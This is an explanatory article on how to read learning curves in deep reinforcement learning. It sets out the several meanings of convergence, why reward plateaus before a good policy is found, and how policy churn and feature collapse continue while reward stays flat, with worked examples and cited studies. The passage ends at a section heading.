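# Learning curves as evidence of convergence in deep reinforcement learning

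## What does a learning curve show, and what does it mean for an agent to have converged?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a set of mathematics problems. After each action, the environment changes and the agent sometimes receives a numerical reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent contains a neural network, and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

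Researchers follow this process with a learning curve, a plot of the reward an agent collects against the amount of training. A typical curve climbs and then levels off. Papers often then describe the agent as converged and use the height of the plateau to measure how good the method is. But "converged" has several meanings, and the curve is direct evidence for only one of them.

### A maze and its vocabulary

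*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a guide to running experiments, begins with the example of an agent in a small maze. The agent moves from square to square until it reaches a goal, which ends the episode, and then returns to the start for the next one. It receives a reward of 1 for the step that reaches the goal and 0 for every other step.

The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode. In this maze, a discount shrinks the reward by 1% for every step the agent takes, so a quicker route earns more. Reaching the goal in 15 steps gives a return of about 0.86, in 17 steps about 0.84, and in 200 steps about 0.13. Without the discount, every successful episode would have a return of 1, regardless of its length.

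A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. In the maze, it could be a list of one move per square, or a neural network that takes the agent's position and outputs a probability for each move. An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as any other policy's. A value function gives the return the agent can expect from a particular situation if it follows a particular policy from then on. Many algorithms estimate Q-values, which are the expected returns from taking a particular action in a particular situation and following the policy afterwards. An agent with correct Q-values for an optimal policy can act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q-value, which is called the greedy action.

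Early in training the numbers are wrong, and an agent that always chose greedily might never try the corridor that leads to a shorter route, so it has to explore. Under a common rule called epsilon-greedy, the agent takes a random action with some small probability ε and the greedy action the rest of the time. Exploration lowers the return because even an agent whose greedy route is perfect will sometimes step the wrong way. Researchers therefore distinguish training return, which the agent collects while it learns and explores, from evaluation return, which it collects in separate test episodes with learning switched off.

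A run is one complete training of an agent, from its starting state to its last update. The agent's initial weights and exploratory actions are random, and the environment may be too. A seed is the number used to initialize the random number generators that produce this randomness. Runs "with different seeds" have the same settings except for the seed.

### From episodes to a curve

A learning curve is built from one return per episode. Patterson and colleagues plot, at every time step, the return of the episode then in progress, so the curve looks like a staircase. In their first example, a single run, the curve starts just below 0.2 because the agent reached the goal by chance in under 200 steps. It then stays flat at zero for a while because the second episode took so long that its discounted return was almost zero, not because the agent had converged. Near the end, the agent reliably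 reaches the goal in 15 to 17 steps, and the curve stays between 0.84 and 0.86, close to the best possible return.

Most published curves are smoother than this because researchers average returns over recent episodes. Averaging makes trends easier to see but makes individual failures harder to notice. If 99 episodes return 0.86 and one fails completely, the average over the 100 is still 0.85.

They then average over runs. Suppose ten agents each jump from 0 to 0.86 on discovering the route, each at a different moment. The mean climbs in ten small stages and looks like steady improvement, although no agent improved steadily. The mean can also misrepresent the typical agent's return. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents on Mountain Car, a small control task, with the deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the Q-values. The mean return after 100,000 steps was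 about −425, but the most common return was about −450, and a minority of agents reached about −250.

The figures in a results table usually come from the same averaging. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained simulated walking robots for 2 million time steps, took the mean return over the last 100 episodes of each run, and averaged those means over five seeds. The resulting number describes the end of the learning curve, where the experimenters chose to stop training.

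Researchers also choose whether the horizontal axis measures time steps in the environment, episodes, updates to the network, or computing time. Patterson and colleagues imagine one agent that spends 9,999 steps of its first episode mapping the maze, and another that reaches the goal by chance after 100. The mapping agent seems to learn far faster when performance is plotted against episodes, because it is nearly perfect by its second episode, but the difference may vanish when performance is plotted against steps. The long flat stretch at zero in the maze run would also shrink to one point on an episode axis, because it covers a single episode.

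### Five meanings of "it converged"

A plateau is a stretch of the curve over which return shows no clear trend. Someone who points to a plateau and says that the agent has converged may be making any of these claims:

- The return has settled: the average return of the current policy has reached a level and will stay near it as training continues.
- The policy has settled: in every situation, the agent's probabilities of choosing each action have stopped changing.
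- The weights or value estimates have settled: the numbers inside the agent have stopped changing, or are closing in on fixed values.
- The policy is optimal, either globally (no policy does better) or locally (no small change to the weights does better).
- Independent runs agree: training again with other seeds leads to the same return.

A flat curve is direct evidence only about the return, and only over the training that was run. Patterson and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a curve that has been flat for many steps shows the agent's final performance, and they advise running the agent for longer to check that it levels off. This is a sensible way to choose the length of an experiment, but treating the plateau as final performance is still a forecast, because return can stay flat for a long time before rising again.

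The average return can also stay steady while individual returns never settle. In a proof about the convergence of a related learning method, Dayan and Sejnowski point out that independent draws from one distribution have a constant mean, although the draws themselves do not converge. If a maze agent reached the goal in 15 steps in a random half of its episodes and failed in the rest, its smoothed curve would be flat at 0.43.

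Two very small tasks are enough to pull the other claims apart. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, describe an environment with two states, left and right, where the agent chooses at each step which state to occupy next. Staying on the left costs 1, staying on the right costs nothing, and crossing in either direction costs 2. An agent that cares enough about the future should go right and stay there. Now give the policy a single weight θ, the probability of choosing right regardless of the current state. When the discount is slight, the average cost per step is very nearly

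1 + 2θ − 3θ².

The cost per step is 1 when the agent always chooses left (θ = 0). It rises to 4/3 at θ = 1/3 and then falls to 0 when the agent always chooses right (θ = 1). An algorithm that starts at θ = 0.1 and follows the slope downhill therefore moves to θ = 0 and stays there. Its return, policy and weight have all settled, and the policy is locally optimal, but the cost remains 1 when always choosing right would reduce it to 0.

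Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, also use a problem with two states and two actions. They ran a variant of DQN three times, replacing the neural network with a linear function that could represent the optimal Q-values exactly. All three runs started from the same weights, with a greedy policy that was already optimal. One run settled on a suboptimal policy, another ended up switching between two suboptimal policies, and the third settled on the optimal policy.

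A greedy policy can keep changing even when the agent's weights converge. Gopalan and Thoppe give the example of a number that an algorithm pushes down whenever it is positive and up whenever it is not, in steps that shrink over time. The number converges to zero but keeps changing sign. If the agent takes one action when the number is positive and another when it is not, it never stops switching between the two.

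The table assumes an environment and an exploration rate that stay the same throughout.

| If this is true | does this follow? | Answer | Reason or counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| The return has settled | The policy and the value estimates have settled | No | A maze has two routes of 15 steps. The agent keeps switching between them as its estimates shift. |
| The return has settled | The policy is globally optimal | No | Bhandari and Russo's agent stays on the left and pays 1 per step. |
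| The return has settled | Independent runs agree | No | In the same task, a run that starts above θ = 1/3 ends on the right and pays nothing. |
| The policy has settled | The return has settled | Yes | In a fixed environment, the expected return depends only on the policy. |
| The policy has settled | The weights or value estimates have settled | No | All the Q-values in the maze drift upward together, so the same moves stay on top. |
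| The policy has settled | The policy is optimal, or independent runs agree | No | Two of Gopalan and Thoppe's runs settle on different policies, one of them suboptimal. |
| The weights or value estimates have settled | The policy and the return have settled | Only if small changes in the weights make small changes in the policy | A value closes in on zero while its sign, and with it the greedy action, keeps flipping. |
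| The weights or value estimates have settled | The policy is globally optimal, or independent runs agree | No | θ comes to rest at 0 or at 1, depending on where it starts. |
| The policy is optimal now | Anything has settled, or independent runs agree | No | Gopalan and Thoppe's three runs all start with an optimal greedy policy, and two of them leave it. |
| Independent runs agree | Anything has settled | No | Ten maze agents stop before any has found the goal. All have a return of 0 and all are still learning. |
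| Independent runs agree | The policy is globally optimal | No | Every run starts at θ = 0.1, and every run ends on the left. |

If the policy has converged, the return has too, and this is the only implication that holds unconditionally. A reader who infers from a flat curve that the agent has found its final policy is relying on the converse, which can fail.

### What theory guarantees

Some algorithms do come with proofs of convergence, and these are probably one reason why the word carries so much authority. The classical result concerns Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, analysed in its tabular form. The agent keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. When it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes the entry:

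Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

Here γ is the discount factor, 0.99 in the maze, and the maximum is over all actions b available in s′. The learning rate α sets what fraction of the way the old entry moves toward the new estimate. In the maze, the entry for the last move before the goal rises first, then the entries one square further back, and so on until the value of the goal has spread through the whole table.

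Watkins and Dayan proved that every entry converges to its optimal value with probability 1 under three conditions. The rewards must be bounded. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. For each pair of state and action, the learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The infinite sum lets an entry move any distance from a bad starting value, and the finite sum of squares makes the effect of random noise die away. Rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both requirements. A constant rate of 0.1 fails the requirement on the squares, so the entries keep fluctuating if the environment's outcomes are random.

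This guarantee is strong because it covers both the convergence of the value estimates and their optimality. Watkins and Dayan note that the optimal values are unique but the optimal policy may not be, so the theorem does not guarantee a single final policy. It also describes the limit of endless training, so it cannot establish how long convergence takes or whether a run that stopped after 2 million steps had converged. Training return may also stay below the optimum for as long as the agent explores.

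Policy gradient methods instead adjust the policy's weights directly, in the direction that raises expected return. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues proved in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that, for one such method, the gradient of performance tends to zero. A point where the gradient is zero is a stationary point, from which no small step brings a first-order improvement. Their conditions include bounded rewards, a policy that varies smoothly with its weights, step sizes that shrink to zero but add up to infinity, and a value function whose form matches the policy. The theorem also assumes that each update averages exactly over all states and actions and uses a value function that has already finished fitting. Practical algorithms work from samples and update the policy and value function at the same time.

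A stationary point need not be a good policy, or even a locally optimal one. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies* (2019) relies on a modified algorithm and further assumptions to rule out saddle points, which are flat places from which some directions still lead upward. Bhandari and Russo give conditions under which every stationary point is globally optimal. Their main condition is that if the agent works out the best action in each state, assuming it will follow its current policy afterwards, the resulting policy must also be in the set of available policies. A table that allows any action probabilities in each state meets this condition. Their two-state example does not, because the improvement on "always go left" is "stay where you are", and the example allows only policies that ignore the current state.

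Neural networks remove most of this protection. Watkins and Dayan already warned that Q-learning may not converge correctly without the look-up table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) examines the usual explanation, which is that three ingredients together can make the weights grow without limit. The first is function approximation, in which one set of weights serves many states, so a change for one state alters the others. The second is bootstrapping, in which the algorithm updates estimates toward other estimates. The third is off-policy learning, in which the agent learns about one policy from data collected with another. DQN has all three. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) says that the behaviour of Q-learning with function approximation is still not fully understood, and that the method can be unstable even when the function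 is linear.

Convergence proofs exist for neural networks, but they rely on strong assumptions. In *Neural Policy Gradient Methods*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2019) prove that one policy gradient method converges to a globally optimal policy, using two-layer networks with a very large number of units and data that the agent samples independently. Bhandari and Russo observe that networks in this regime behave essentially like kernel functions, a simpler class of model. For DQN, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2023 theorem by Zhang and colleagues in which the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the size of the store of past experience. The theorem's most notable assumption is that the network can represent the true Q-values exactly. This does not guarantee convergence by itself, since Gopalan and Thoppe's linear function could also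 represent the true Q-values exactly, and two of their three runs still ended on suboptimal policies.

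## Why can reward stop rising before the agent has found a good policy?

A learning curve can flatten far below the best possible return for several reasons, and it looks much the same in each case. Finding the cause requires another measurement, such as how random the policy still is or how often the agent meets the reward it is missing. The remedy depends on the cause. More training may help an agent that is learning slowly, but it won't help one whose learning rate has reached zero.

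### The policy has become nearly deterministic

Many policy networks end in a softmax, a function that turns a score θ(a) for each action a into a probability:

p(a) = exp(θ(a)) / (sum of exp(θ(b)) over all actions b)

Suppose that an episode consists of a single action, which earns the reward r(a). The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the score of action a is then

p(a) × (r(a) − average reward).

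The bracketed term raises the scores of actions that are better than average. The factor p(a) makes the increase smaller for actions the agent rarely takes, so an excellent action with a tiny probability has almost no effect on learning.

In the example below, the agent has nearly settled on the second-best of three actions, and its average reward is 0.7994. The last column shows how much one update with a step size of 1 changes each action's probability.

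| Action | Reward | Probability | Gradient of its score | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 0.001 | +0.0002 | −0.0000004 |
| Second best | 0.8 | 0.998 | +0.0006 | +0.0000018 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.001 | −0.0008 | −0.0000014 |

The best action's score rises, but the second-best action's score rises three times as fast. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the best action becomes less likely. This continues until the worst action is about half as likely as the best one.

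If the agent keeps following the exact gradient with a step size of 1, the probability of the best action falls to about 0.00087 over the first 1,000 updates. It returns to 0.001 after about 2,500 updates and passes one half after about 6,000. An agent that starts with equal probabilities passes one half after five updates. The average reward stays between 0.799 and 0.801 for the first 5,000 updates, which looks flat on an ordinary plot. A practical agent also has to estimate the gradient from samples. If it takes 100 actions between updates, about nine in ten batches don't include the best action.

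In longer tasks the delay can be far worse. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, proved that the method can need

(1/η) |S|^(2^Ω(1/(1−γ)))

updates, where η is the step size, |S| is the number of states and Ω means "at least in proportion to". The exponent itself grows exponentially with 1/(1−γ), which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99. This holds even with exact gradients and a favourable starting policy. It is a worst-case result, though, and does not describe the typical task.

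The relevant measurement is the policy's entropy, which is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. In the example it is 0.016, against a maximum of 1.10 for three actions. Low entropy alone doesn't establish why reward stopped rising, because an optimal policy may also be deterministic. A researcher can make the agent take other actions in the situations it visits and see whether any leads to a higher return.

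A common remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy random. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) tests a different remedy on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method that limits how far each round of updates moves the policy. The modified PPO kept a higher entropy without a bonus. After 1 billion steps of the game Craftax, it outperformed ordinary PPO without bonuses and was competitive with versions that used them.

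### Exploration never reaches the better reward

An agent may never find the reward it is missing, even while it still acts quite randomly. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much this can slow learning in a task simple enough to solve mathematically. The agent outputs a single number and earns more the closer it is to a target. Under a "dense" reward, the penalty grows with the square of the distance, so every attempt shows which direction is better. Under a "sparse" reward, the payoff is a narrow bell curve around the target and is practically zero elsewhere.

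In the simplest version, the agent adjusts only its average output. With the dense reward, learning time grows with the logarithm of the starting distance, so starting ten times further away adds only a fixed delay. With the sparse reward, the time grows roughly as

exp(d²/2) / d²

where d is the starting distance divided by the effective width of the target. That width combines the width of the bell curve with the agent's own exploration noise. Starting six widths away instead of three makes learning more than 100,000 times slower, because the gradient is proportional to the chance of hitting the target.

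Penalizing effort creates a second problem. The agent can now do reasonably well by outputting a number near zero and ignoring the target. If it starts near this solution, which Vastola and colleagues call quitting, the gradient keeps it there, so more training does not help.

Even this model can avoid the slowdown when the target depends on inputs that vary a lot from episode to episode. The agent's errors then spread its outputs more widely, so it hits the target more often, and learning time can grow with only the cube of the distance. The model is also highly simplified, with one action per episode, a linear policy, and no value function. Vastola and colleagues expect that adding a value function would ease some of the difficulty.

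Agents did something very like quitting in early experiments with Craftax, a survival game that Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built to test learning agents. The player gathers materials, makes tools and weapons, and descends through nine increasingly dangerous floors. At first, every achievement was worth one point. Agents usually died quickly when they entered the dungeons, so they learned to stay out. Matthews and colleagues responded by making achievements worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points, depending on difficulty.

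To identify this cause, a researcher can count how often the missing reward occurs in the training data, then start some episodes closer to it. If the agent then learns, the obstacle was reaching the reward. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison in Craftax, using a system in which a language model writes practice levels for the agent. One rule rejected levels that started deep in the dungeon without the usual route down. In one pair of runs, 0 of 25 levels for fighting a particular dungeon enemy began on the enemy's floor or deeper with the rule, compared with 32 of 33 without it. Removing the rule raised final return in all three pairs of runs, by 1.7 to 2.5 points from an average of about 45, and the agents became much better at the skills needed deeper in the dungeon.

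Berseth proposes a more general check, which compares the return of the learned policy with that of the best episodes the agent produced during training. If even the best episodes are no better than the plateau, poor exploration is probably the cause. If they are much better, the agent found good behaviour but failed to learn it.

In Berseth's experiments, agents often performed far below their own best episodes. DQN did so even on a deterministic version of the simple arcade game Space Invaders. Across several harder games, the gap did not close with further training. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations widened the gap, which suggests that better exploration alone would not have raised the reward at which those agents levelled off. In random environments the comparison is less reliable because the best episodes are partly due to luck. Berseth therefore also uses the average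 of the top 5% of episodes, which reduces the effect of luck but does not remove it.

### Learning one part of the task holds back another

Most tasks have parts, such as different levels, opponents or starting positions, and one network has to handle them all. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, showed how sharing a network in this way can produce a plateau by itself. Their smallest example has two situations and two actions. Action 1 is correct in situation 1, action 2 is correct in situation 2, and a correct action gives a reward of 1. The policy has separate weights for each situation, plus one shared weight that favours the same action in both.

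Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations. Under exact policy gradient learning with very small steps, J₁ changes at the rate

2J₁²(1−J₁)² − J₁(1−J₁)J₂(1−J₂)

and the rate for J₂ is the same with the subscripts exchanged. The first term is the agent's progress in situation 1. The second is the damage done through the shared weight while the agent learns about situation 2.

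Suppose the agent is already better at situation 1, with J₁ = 0.5 and J₂ = 0.1. Then J₁ rises at a rate of 0.10 while J₂ falls at 0.006, so the agent improves overall while getting worse at situation 2. If it reaches J₁ = 0.99 and J₂ = 0.01, the total rises at only 0.0002, about 500 times more slowly than before. The agent has almost nothing left to learn in situation 1, and it acts correctly too rarely in situation 2 to learn much there. Its learning curve looks flat at half the maximum, although the agent will eventually reach the optimum.

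When Schaul and colleagues simulated many runs from poor starting policies, 20% of the runs passed through a stretch where the rate of improvement was 0.00001 or less. Larger versions of the problem had worse plateaus. With eight situations and eight actions, the learning curves went through several, each exponentially longer than the one before.

The plateau occurs only with both the shared weight and data that depend on the agent's current behaviour. Giving each situation its own network largely removed it, as did learning from actions chosen uniformly at random. Supervised learning, where the agent is told the right action, has no such plateau even with the shared weight. Researchers should therefore plot the return for each part of the task separately. Interference is a plausible explanation if one part improves while another stalls or declines, and more plausible if the plateau disappears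 when each part has its own network.

The same side effects occur in full-sized networks. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, define churn as the changes an update makes to a network's outputs in situations outside the training batch. They added a penalty on churn to several standard algorithms, which improved learning speed or final performance in a range of games and simulated control tasks.

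### The steps are too small or too large

Sometimes reward stops rising because the learning rate has become too small for the policy to change much. Many experiments reduce the learning rate during training. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), for instance, uses a learning rate for Craftax that starts at 0.0002 and shrinks over a run of 1 billion steps. If a schedule falls linearly to zero, the learning rate over the last tenth of the run averages 5% of its initial value. The curve is then likely to level off near the end of the run, whether the run lasts 1 billion steps or 10 billion. Stretching the schedule over a longer run shows whether it caused the plateau, because if it did, the plateau will come later.

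Updates can also shrink relative to the weights while the learning rate stays constant. Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through them, so multiplying all the weights in the preceding layer by 10 leaves the output unchanged. But the gradient for those weights becomes 10 times smaller. Because the weights are also 10 times larger, the relative change from an ordinary gradient step is 100 times smaller. With Adam, a common optimizer that compensates for the size of the gradient, the relative change is still about 10 times smaller. If weights grow throughout training, learning gradually slows. The signs are a falling ratio of update size to weight size and ever smaller changes in the policy.

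Steps that are too large can produce an equally flat curve. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, compare PPO to finding the bottom of a bowl from noisy measurements of its slope. In their example the bowl is xᵀx in 50 dimensions, and the noise in the gradient has a standard deviation of 3/√50. With a step size s, the distance from the bottom eventually settles around

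√(9s / (4(1−s))).

This is about 4.5 for a step size of 0.9, 0.5 for 0.1 and 0.08 for 0.003. Large steps bring the search near the bottom quickly but then repeatedly move it away again, while small steps get closer but take much longer.

In PPO, reward can stall because the policy moves too far between one round of data collection and the next. Beukman and colleagues varied the size of this step while training an agent to control 512 different simulated robot bodies. With large steps, the success rate stalled early, although the gradients and the changes in the policy remained large. When they reduced the step size of a stalled agent, it began improving immediately and reached the level of agents that had used the smaller steps throughout. Increasing the step size of a good agent made it fall to the lower plateau. Tuning the learning rate did not solve the problem, because the learning rate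 mainly governs the updates within a round.

Beukman and colleagues' remedy is to collect experience from many more copies of the environment, which reduces both the noise and the effective step. In Kinetix, a large collection of two-dimensional physics puzzles, the agent trained with the standard setup of about 2,000 copies stopped improving at around 5 billion steps and later got worse. With more than a million copies, the agent was still improving at a trillion steps. This is strong evidence that the original plateau was not a limit of the task or of PPO. But they studied only tasks with frequent rewards, so the remedy may do little for an agent that never finds the reward.

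### The network has lost its ability to learn

A network that has trained for a long time can become worse at learning new things than a freshly initialized one. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It is a particular risk in reinforcement learning because the agent's data and targets keep changing as its policy changes, so the network has to keep revising what it learned.

Reward can stop rising early if many of the network's units become inactive. The common ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If training makes a unit's input negative in every situation the agent meets, its output and the gradient for its incoming weights are always zero, so the unit stops learning and contributes nothing. A network with many such units is effectively smaller than it appears.

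Tang and Berseth summarize work in which the network's internal representations became less useful late in training. The problem was severe, and could end in collapse, when the algorithm made many updates for each new piece of experience, which researchers do to learn more from limited data. In that work, reinitializing part or all of the network and adding normalization were simple and effective remedies.

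A researcher can also test a stalled agent by reinitializing some of its layers while keeping its stored experience. If the return drops at first and then climbs past the old plateau, the old weights were probably the obstacle. Another test is to give the stalled network and a new network the same data and compare how well they fit it. Beukman and colleagues' robot agents, however, resumed learning with their old weights as soon as the steps became smaller, so they had not lost the ability to learn.

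### The return really is at its maximum

A curve also flattens when no other policy would earn a higher return, as in the small maze, where the best possible return is known. In most tasks it is unknown. Failing to find a better policy is weak evidence that none exists, since every cause above would produce the same failure. It is stronger evidence if the agent's return nearly reaches a known upper bound. Finding a single better policy would rule out this explanation.

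Even when the maximum return is known, a return close to it can hide a weakness in the policy. Craftax-Classic, a simpler game than Craftax, has 22 achievements worth one point each. Matthews and colleagues report that PPO averages 90% of the optimal reward there after 1 billion steps. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examines a PPO agent at 10 billion steps, where the gains from further training begin to diminish. The agent managed almost every achievement in each episode, but it collected a diamond in only 35% of 10,000 test episodes. Collecting one every time would add 0.65 points, or 3% of the maximum, so the agent's failure at one of the hardest parts of the game is barely visible on a plot of total return.

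The nominal maximum may also be unreachable. Some of the randomly generated puzzles in Kinetix have no solution, so even a perfect agent would score below 100%. A plateau at 70% could then be close to optimal, but checking this requires an estimate of how many puzzles are solvable.

### Craftax: a level that was not a ceiling

The full version of Craftax has a maximum return of 226, and for some time agents seemed stuck at a small fraction of it. In 2024 Matthews and colleagues ran PPO, with and without memory, and several exploration methods. They concluded that existing methods made little progress in 1 billion steps. They knew the game could be beaten because one of them, an expert on its rules, had completed every achievement in a single game after about five hours of play.

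Zhu and colleagues measured an average return of 36.6 for PPO with a transformer memory after about 1 billion steps. After 2 billion steps, the return was only modestly higher at 41.9, which is 19% of the maximum. Their own system, which chooses practice tasks by fixed rules, reached 46.7. Published systems in which large language models write the practice levels had reached 45.9 and 48.6. Because such different approaches ended up within 7 points of each other, a reader could easily have taken that level as the limit of current methods.

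*Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) reports a return of 162, 71% of the maximum. The agent makes armour, learns to cast fireballs and fights its way down to the sixth dungeon level. It has 14 million weights and learned from scratch with PPO and an LSTM, a long-established type of memory network. Getting past the earlier plateau therefore required neither a new family of algorithms nor practice levels written by a language model.

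The most obvious change is the amount of training, which was 20 billion steps instead of 2 billion, but that may not be the whole explanation. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, doubling the training from 1 billion to 2 billion steps added about 5 points, and continuing at 5 points per doubling would give only about 59 at 20 billion. Either progress speeds up a great deal once the agent has learned certain skills, or other differences in the network and settings also mattered. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because several things changed at once.

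Progress should speed up in places because each skill an agent masters brings others within range. Cornelisse let a randomly initialized network play 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps each. It placed a stone in about 1% of episodes and entered the dungeon in 0.4%, but 53 of the 67 achievements looked out of reach without learning. An agent cannot learn to beat the enemies on the third floor until it can survive long enough to meet them. While it is still acquiring the skill that opens the next part of the game, its curve can look flat. Even an agent that scores 162 has 64 points left to collect, and the final boss is two levels further down.

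## What can still change while the reward stays flat?

An agent whose reward has plateaued may still be changing a great deal. It may choose different actions from one update to the next without affecting its reward, or its network may be deteriorating in a way that lowers the return only later. Policies can also differ in ways that the plotted reward does not measure.

### The greedy policy keeps changing

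DQN's greedy policy changes whenever a different action comes to have the highest Q-value. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often this happens. For a state s, they define the change from an old policy π to a new policy π′ as

W(s) = ½ × (sum of |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)| over all actions a).

W is the amount of probability that has moved from some actions to others in a given state. For a greedy policy, W is 1 if the preferred action has changed and 0 if it hasn't, so the average of W over many states is the fraction of them in which the preferred action has changed.

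The measurement is easy because DQN already keeps an older copy of its network, the target network, to calculate the values it learns toward. Schaul and colleagues compared the two networks' preferred actions at moments when this copy was exactly one update behind, using states from the agent's stored experience.

In a typical DQN run on Atari games, a single gradient update changes the greedy action in about 10% of states. The average over the tested games was about 9% for Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, and about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with memory. At a rate of 10%, the greedy action in the average state changes about a million times over 10 million updates. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000.

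This policy churn continues after the return has levelled off. In Pong, where the trained agent was arguably optimal, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update. If those changes were spread evenly over the states, the greedy action would change at least once in more than half of them within 14 updates. Double DQN makes one update every 16 frames, so 14 updates take about four seconds of play.

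The return can stay flat despite this because many choices matter very little, like the choice between two equally short routes through the maze. When a character is in mid-fall, the agent's choice of action may have no effect at all. Schaul and colleagues use the term "null space" for the set of policies with the same value as a given policy in every state. If the null space around an optimal policy is large, the agent can keep changing its policy without losing reward.

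But duplicate actions do not explain why the changes happen so often. Churn was similar in games with very different numbers of duplicate actions, and most switches were not between equivalent actions. Schaul and colleagues tested other explanations by altering the training of Double DQN after 50 million frames. Churn remained high when they fixed the distribution of training data, and also when the network learned from observed returns instead of its own estimates. It fell sharply only when they restricted learning to a linear function.

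They conclude that churn probably requires both a nonlinear network, in which an update for one state can affect all the others, and noisy updates. Small differences between Q-values make switches easier. If two actions have values of 5.02 and 5.01, an error of 0.02 in one can reverse their order. Consistent with this, churn fell substantially under an algorithm that widens the gap between the best action and the rest.

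### Churn can help the agent explore

Because the greedy policy changes so quickly, an agent that always acts greedily still tries many different actions. To test whether this is enough exploration, Schaul and colleagues compared four versions of Double DQN. The standard version took a random action 1% of the time. Another took no random actions after the first 2% of training, and it still performed well in many games.

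The other two versions removed much of the churn from the agent's behaviour by using the target network to choose actions. This network stayed fixed for 120,000 frames, or 7,500 updates, at a time. Performance sometimes fell when the agent still took random actions, and it collapsed in most games when the agent took none. Churn had evidently been providing exploration that researchers would normally credit to random actions.

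This seems to conflict with the work of Tang and Berseth, who improved learning by penalizing churn. They describe a cycle in which unintended changes to the value estimates alter the policy, unintended changes to the policy alter the next value estimates, and the errors accumulate. Both findings can hold if agents churn more than exploration requires. Schaul and colleagues found that an agent kept most of the benefit when the network choosing its actions changed only about once every 1,000 updates. Reducing churn moderately could then make learning more stable without removing much exploration.

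### A good policy can collapse

Some changes that don't show in the reward eventually destroy a good policy. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks. Performance collapsed in three of the games, including Phoenix and Name This Game, and in three of the robot tasks.

They traced the problem to the last hidden layer of the policy network. The outputs of this layer, called features, are all the information the final layer has for choosing an action. Four measurements showed the features deteriorating:

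| Measurement | What it captures | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation norm | The size of the signals in the layer before its activation function | Steady growth |
| Feature rank | The number of independent directions needed to account for 99% of the variation in the features | A fall, in Atari to single digits |
| Dead neurons | Units whose output is zero, or practically constant, across a batch of situations | A growing number |
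| Capacity loss | The error left after a copy of the network trains for a fixed time to imitate a randomly initialized network | A rise, especially a sharp one |

The pre-activation norm grew in every task. Feature rank fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot experiments, which tested each robot with two activation functions. More agents deteriorated than collapsed, so these measurements are better read as warnings than as predictions. They are useful because the deterioration builds up throughout training, while the return may still look good.

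In a fully collapsed network, every unit in the last hidden layer is dead, so the output depends only on constant terms in the final layer. The agent then chooses from the same nearly uniform distribution of actions in every situation. The policy's entropy is high, so a researcher watching only for low entropy would miss the problem. A better check is whether the action probabilities still differ between situations.

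PPO is designed to prevent such drastic changes. When an action turns out better than expected, PPO raises its probability, but the incentive to raise it further disappears once the probability has grown by a set proportion, often 20%. This limit applies to each situation separately, so it works poorly if the network can no longer tell situations apart.

Moalla and colleagues analyse a case with one live unit and two actions. For example, suppose the unit's output is 1 in situation x and 2 in situation y. The probability of the first action is

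1 / (1 + exp(−d × output))

where d is the difference between the two actions' weights. At first d is 0, so the probability is 0.5 in both situations. If the first action does well in both, PPO raises d. The probability in y reaches the limit of 0.6 first, when d is about 0.20, and the updates for y stop. But the updates for x continue until d is about 0.41. By then the probability is 0.6 in x and 0.69 in y, well past the limit.

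In experiments, too, the largest violations of the limit occurred around the collapse. The agent could not recover because capacity loss had risen sharply and further updates barely improved the policy. This failure to recover is an extreme case of the loss of plasticity that can also cause a plateau.

The collapse came sooner when the agent made more passes over each batch of experience. With fewer passes it still came if training lasted long enough, so a curve that stops earlier can look stable. When Moalla and colleagues added a penalty on changes in the pre-activations, the features deteriorated less and no agent collapsed in Phoenix or Name This Game. This is good evidence that the deterioration contributes to the collapse, although they argue for a causal link mainly around the time of the collapse. They tested fairly small networks without memory or normalization layers, so larger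 modern agents may behave differently.

### A single run that collapsed and recovered

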